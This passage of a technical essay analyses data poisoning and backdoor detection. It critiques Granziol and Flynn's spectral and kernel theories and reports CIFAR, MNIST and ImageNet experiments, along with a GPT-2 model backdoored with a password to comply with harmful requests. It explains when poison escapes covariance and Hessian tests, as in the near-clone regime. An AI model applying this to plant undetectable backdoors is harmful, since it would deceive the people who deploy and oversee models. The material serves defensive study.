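which is positive only if ℓ′ exceeds σ²(1 − 4ε). When poison is rare, the spike therefore has to be about σ², however large the dataset is. The BBP threshold is lower than σ² whenever there are more data points than coordinates. In the running example with 5% poison, the average triggered input changes sides at a separation of 4.2. This corresponds to a spike of 0.84, compared with the threshold of 0.5. A linear model with good clean features can thus resist most poison that is too weak to produce an outlier, and more data increases the margin.

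### Fitting the model to a finite sample

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse a similar regression when p and n grow together. The features of their clean points are Gaussian noise with variance 1, and half the points are labelled +1 and half −1. The attacker takes points from the −1 half, equal to a share ε of the whole dataset, shifts them by Δ and relabels them +1. The model is fitted by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a regularisation penalty λ‖β‖². The penalty discourages large coefficients, more strongly as λ increases.

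They prove that the score of a new triggered input has a Gaussian distribution in the limit. After a correction and some simplification, its mean is

hε‖Δ‖²/(1 + hε‖Δ‖²),

where h is the average of x/(x + λ) over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The published mean is twice as large. The proof assumes that the original labels cancel out, but they don't, because all the poisoned points come from the −1 half. The published formula would also give a very strong trigger an average score of 2, although every poisoned training point has the label 1.

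Without regularisation, and with fewer coordinates than data points, h is 1. The mean is then ℓ/(σ² + ℓ) again, except that ℓ loses its factor of 1 − ε because the paper's model has no intercept b. Sampling noise does not change the average effect, but it makes β inaccurate, so the scores of new inputs vary with a standard deviation of about √(γ/(1 − γ)), or 0.58 in the running example.

Granziol and Flynn measure the attack by the share of triggered inputs that score above zero, which is 50% without poison. The table gives this share for the running example with 5% poison, calculated from their limit with the corrected mean.

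| Separation | Spike | Outlier | Share above zero, no regularisation | Share above zero, very strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | No | 61% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.43 | No | 70% | 81% |
| 3.24 | 0.50 | At the threshold | 72% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.76 | Yes | 78% | 93% |
| 6 | 1.71 | Yes | 87% | 99.9% |

A poison at a separation of 3 leaves the limit of the top eigenvalue unchanged but brings 20 to 31 more of every 100 triggered inputs above zero. The poison therefore has a real effect, though it isn't a dependable backdoor.

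Regularisation helps the attacker here. At the threshold, setting λ = 1 reduces the average score from 0.34 to 0.20, but it reduces the noise in the scores even more, so the share above zero rises from 72% to 79%. Granziol and Flynn find that regularisation can help or hinder the poison, depending on the setting. With about 1% poison and values like those of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits (γ ≈ 0.013), they find that more regularisation tends to make the poison more effective. Their CIFAR-10 experiments agree at low poison rates, where weaker weight decay (the usual form of regularisation in neural networks) reduced attack success.

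More data also reduces the noise in β. If the attacker holds the separation at 3.24 and lowers ε to keep the spike at the threshold, the share above zero without regularisation rises from 72% with 4,000 points to 82% with 400,000, although the average score falls from 0.34 to 0.05. If the attacker instead holds ε at 5% and reduces the separation, the share eventually returns to 50%, because the shift becomes small compared with the ordinary variation between inputs.

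Adding clean data to a fixed batch of poisoned points weakens both their effect and the outlier they produce. For 200 points at a separation of 4, the share above zero falls from 78% in a dataset of 4,000 to 68% in one of 40,000 and 56% in one of 400,000. This model therefore doesn't reproduce the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents backdoored language models of every size.

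### Looking for poison in the trained model

Granziol and Flynn recommend applying a spectral test to the input Hessian instead. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and it describes how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. For the regression above, it is proportional to ββᵀ, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is in the direction of β.

The paper argues that the Hessian with respect to the weights cannot reveal poison. For linear regression, that matrix is the sample covariance, apart from scaling and centring. The paper claims that poison should not produce outliers in it, because the poison fraction is small and the trigger is weak compared with the differences between classes. This claim is too general, because in the paper's own random-data model the poison produces an outlier once it exceeds the BBP threshold.

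The input Hessian is not necessarily more sensitive. Granziol and Flynn prove that β has a nonzero component along the trigger and vanishing components along any fixed direction perpendicular to it. But in 1,000 dimensions these small components add up. At the BBP threshold in the running example, β makes an angle of about 80 degrees with Δ (calculated from their limits without regularisation), so a defender who inspected it would see mostly noise. The noise is much lower when γ is small, as it is for MNIST.

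In an experiment on MNIST, 10% of the images of digits other than 0 were marked with a small cross and relabelled 0. Softmax regression, a linear model for several classes, was then trained on the poisoned data. It labelled 79.8% of marked test images as 0, counting only images that both it and the clean model classified correctly without the cross. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 88.24% to 87.75%. The top eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly showed the cross. Removing each image's component along the poisoned part of that eigenvector was effective against the attack and had little effect on ordinary images.

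By contrast, as the poison fraction fell for a deep, 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the outlying eigenvalue disappeared well before the attack stopped working. The same happened on ImageNet. The learning rate (the size of the training steps) also mattered. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded 77% of the time at one rate and 2% of the time at a third of that rate. The two networks were 89% and 85% accurate on clean images, respectively. A theory based only on ε, ‖Δ‖, σ, p and n cannot account for the difference in attack success unless the learning rate changes the separation or the noise.

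In a small test, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a password. When tokens were ranked by the size of their entries in the top eigenvector, the password's tokens rose from below 30,000th place to between 57th and 97th. The largest entry was still about 40 times larger than that of any password token, so a defender who did not know the password would probably have overlooked it.

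### Kernel regression and the shape of the score

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score from an input's similarity to each training point, as measured by a function k called the kernel. Kernel ridge regression is a common idealisation of very wide neural networks, in which the kernel stays fixed during training.

The theory assumes that m poisoned points with the label +1 form a tight cluster at a point ζ, and that at a triggered input x₀ the poison outweighs the other data. The cluster then raises the score at x₀ by

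k(x₀, ζ) · m/(nλ + m k(ζ, ζ)).

This grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. In the linear case, with inputs measured from the clean mean and x₀ = ζ = Δ, it becomes ε‖Δ‖²/(λ + ε‖Δ‖²). This has the same form as ℓ/(σ² + ℓ), with the ridge penalty λ in place of the noise variance σ².

Granziol measures the poison's visibility by the squared slope of the score at x₀, which is the only nonzero eigenvalue of one part of the input Hessian. If the kernel and the positions of x₀ and ζ are fixed, the squared slope is proportional to the square of the rise in the score, so a weak poison affects the model more than it affects the squared slope.

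For a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−r²/2L²), where r is the distance between the two points and L is the length scale over which similarity fades. The squared slope is then r²/L⁴ times the squared rise. The score forms a smooth hill around the poisoned cluster, with zero slope at the top. If the triggered input lies close to the top, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the poison has almost its full effect while the slope is nearly zero. Moving x₀ from a distance of L to L/10 increases the effect by 64% and makes the squared slope 37 times smaller (both calculated).

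The abstract describes such an attack as "provably spectrally undetectable", but the proof covers only the squared slope. The input Hessian has a second part, the prediction error multiplied by the curvature of the score, which can be nonzero even where the slope is zero. The result also does not apply to the covariance of the data, where the spike depends on the distance between the poisoned points and the clean ones. Since r is the distance between the poisoned training points and a triggered test input, a tight cluster far from the clean data could have r close to zero and still produce a large outlier in the covariance.

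Granziol also studies a defence that penalises the squared slope of the loss during training. In kernel regression, the penalty reduces the model's capacity to fit both the poison and the rest of the training data, which is the trade-off in the paper's title.

The experiments are better evidence for the defence than two of the arguments offered for it. Granziol writes that the penalty lengthens L and so makes the near-clone regime harder to reach, but the paper defines that regime as r much smaller than L, so a longer L makes it easier to reach. The proof that the penalty steadily shrinks the directions the poison uses leaves out the part of training that fits the data, which could enlarge them again.

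### Experiments on the trade-off

The experiments used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a small L shape as the trigger. Granziol again found that attacks began to work at poison fractions too low for the top eigenvector of the input Hessian to start resembling the trigger. This happened whether the defender had the poisoned training data or only clean data and the trained model.

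Some of the lag came from looking at only one eigenvector. In one series with the poisoned data and the slope penalty, the third eigenvector matched the trigger best at 0.8% poison, the second at 0.9% and 1%, and the first at 2%. At 0.8%, the third eigenvector's squared cosine with the trigger was already 0.67, so a defender who checked the first three eigenvectors could have found the trigger. Natural variation caused a similar problem in the covariance tests on CIFAR-10.

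A poison that is hard for people to see can be easy to detect this way. When the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image, the top eigenvector showed a clear grid pattern with only 0.1% of the data poisoned. Granziol presents this as anecdotal.

The slope penalty protected the network but had a drawback. The table gives results for networks trained with 2% poison and random image crops and flips. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

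| Slope penalty | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 79% | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 7% | 79% | 71% |

The strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, but longer training restored most of it and raised accuracy by four points. This is hard to reconcile with Granziol's conclusion that the combined defence produces the first known networks immune to data poisoning. Longer training did improve the trade-off slightly. At 79% accuracy, attack success was 71% after 450 epochs and 72% after 90.

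The earlier paper *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes another trade-off, between how hard a poison is to detect and how robust it is. Its experiments, which include CLIP, a large image model from OpenAI, suggest that attacks on large models and datasets are easier to detect but more robust.

### What changes when the network learns its features

In the regression, Δ is both the change the trigger makes to an input and the separation between poisoned and clean points, so the poison's effect and the spike depend on the same ℓ. In a deep network, the change and the separation can be different vectors.

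Granziol reports distances between mean representations in the last layer before the output, for CIFAR-10 networks with 1% poison and planes as the target class. The mean for ships was 5.2 from the mean for clean planes without the trigger, and 1.6 with it. The trigger must therefore have moved the ships' mean by at least 3.6, which is why the attack works. But a defender who examines the images labelled "plane" sees only the remaining separation of 1.6. The other classes followed the same pattern, with distances of 5.1 to 6.2 without the trigger and 1.1 to 1.8 with it.

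If poisoned images made up 10% of those labelled "plane", a separation of 1.8 would give a spike of about 0.29. The clean planes had a total variance of about 4.8. Whether the spike stands out depends on how that variance is spread across directions, which isn't reported. Granziol connects the merging to neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer representations to gather around one point per class when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. The more completely the poisoned images merge with their new class, the less separation is left for a covariance test at that layer to detect.

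Training can instead amplify the poison's signal at other layers, as it did with the one-pixel mark on CIFAR-10 images. The size of the attacker's change to the input therefore poorly predicts ℓ in the representation. A poison far below the threshold in the pixels can be above it in one layer and below it again in the next.

Granziol and Flynn state that their theory does not extend to deep architectures and covers only a signal shared by all the poisoned points. The kernel theory does not account for a kernel that changes as the network learns. For fixed representations at a given layer, the spike formula still holds exactly, but ℓ no longer determines how well the attack works.
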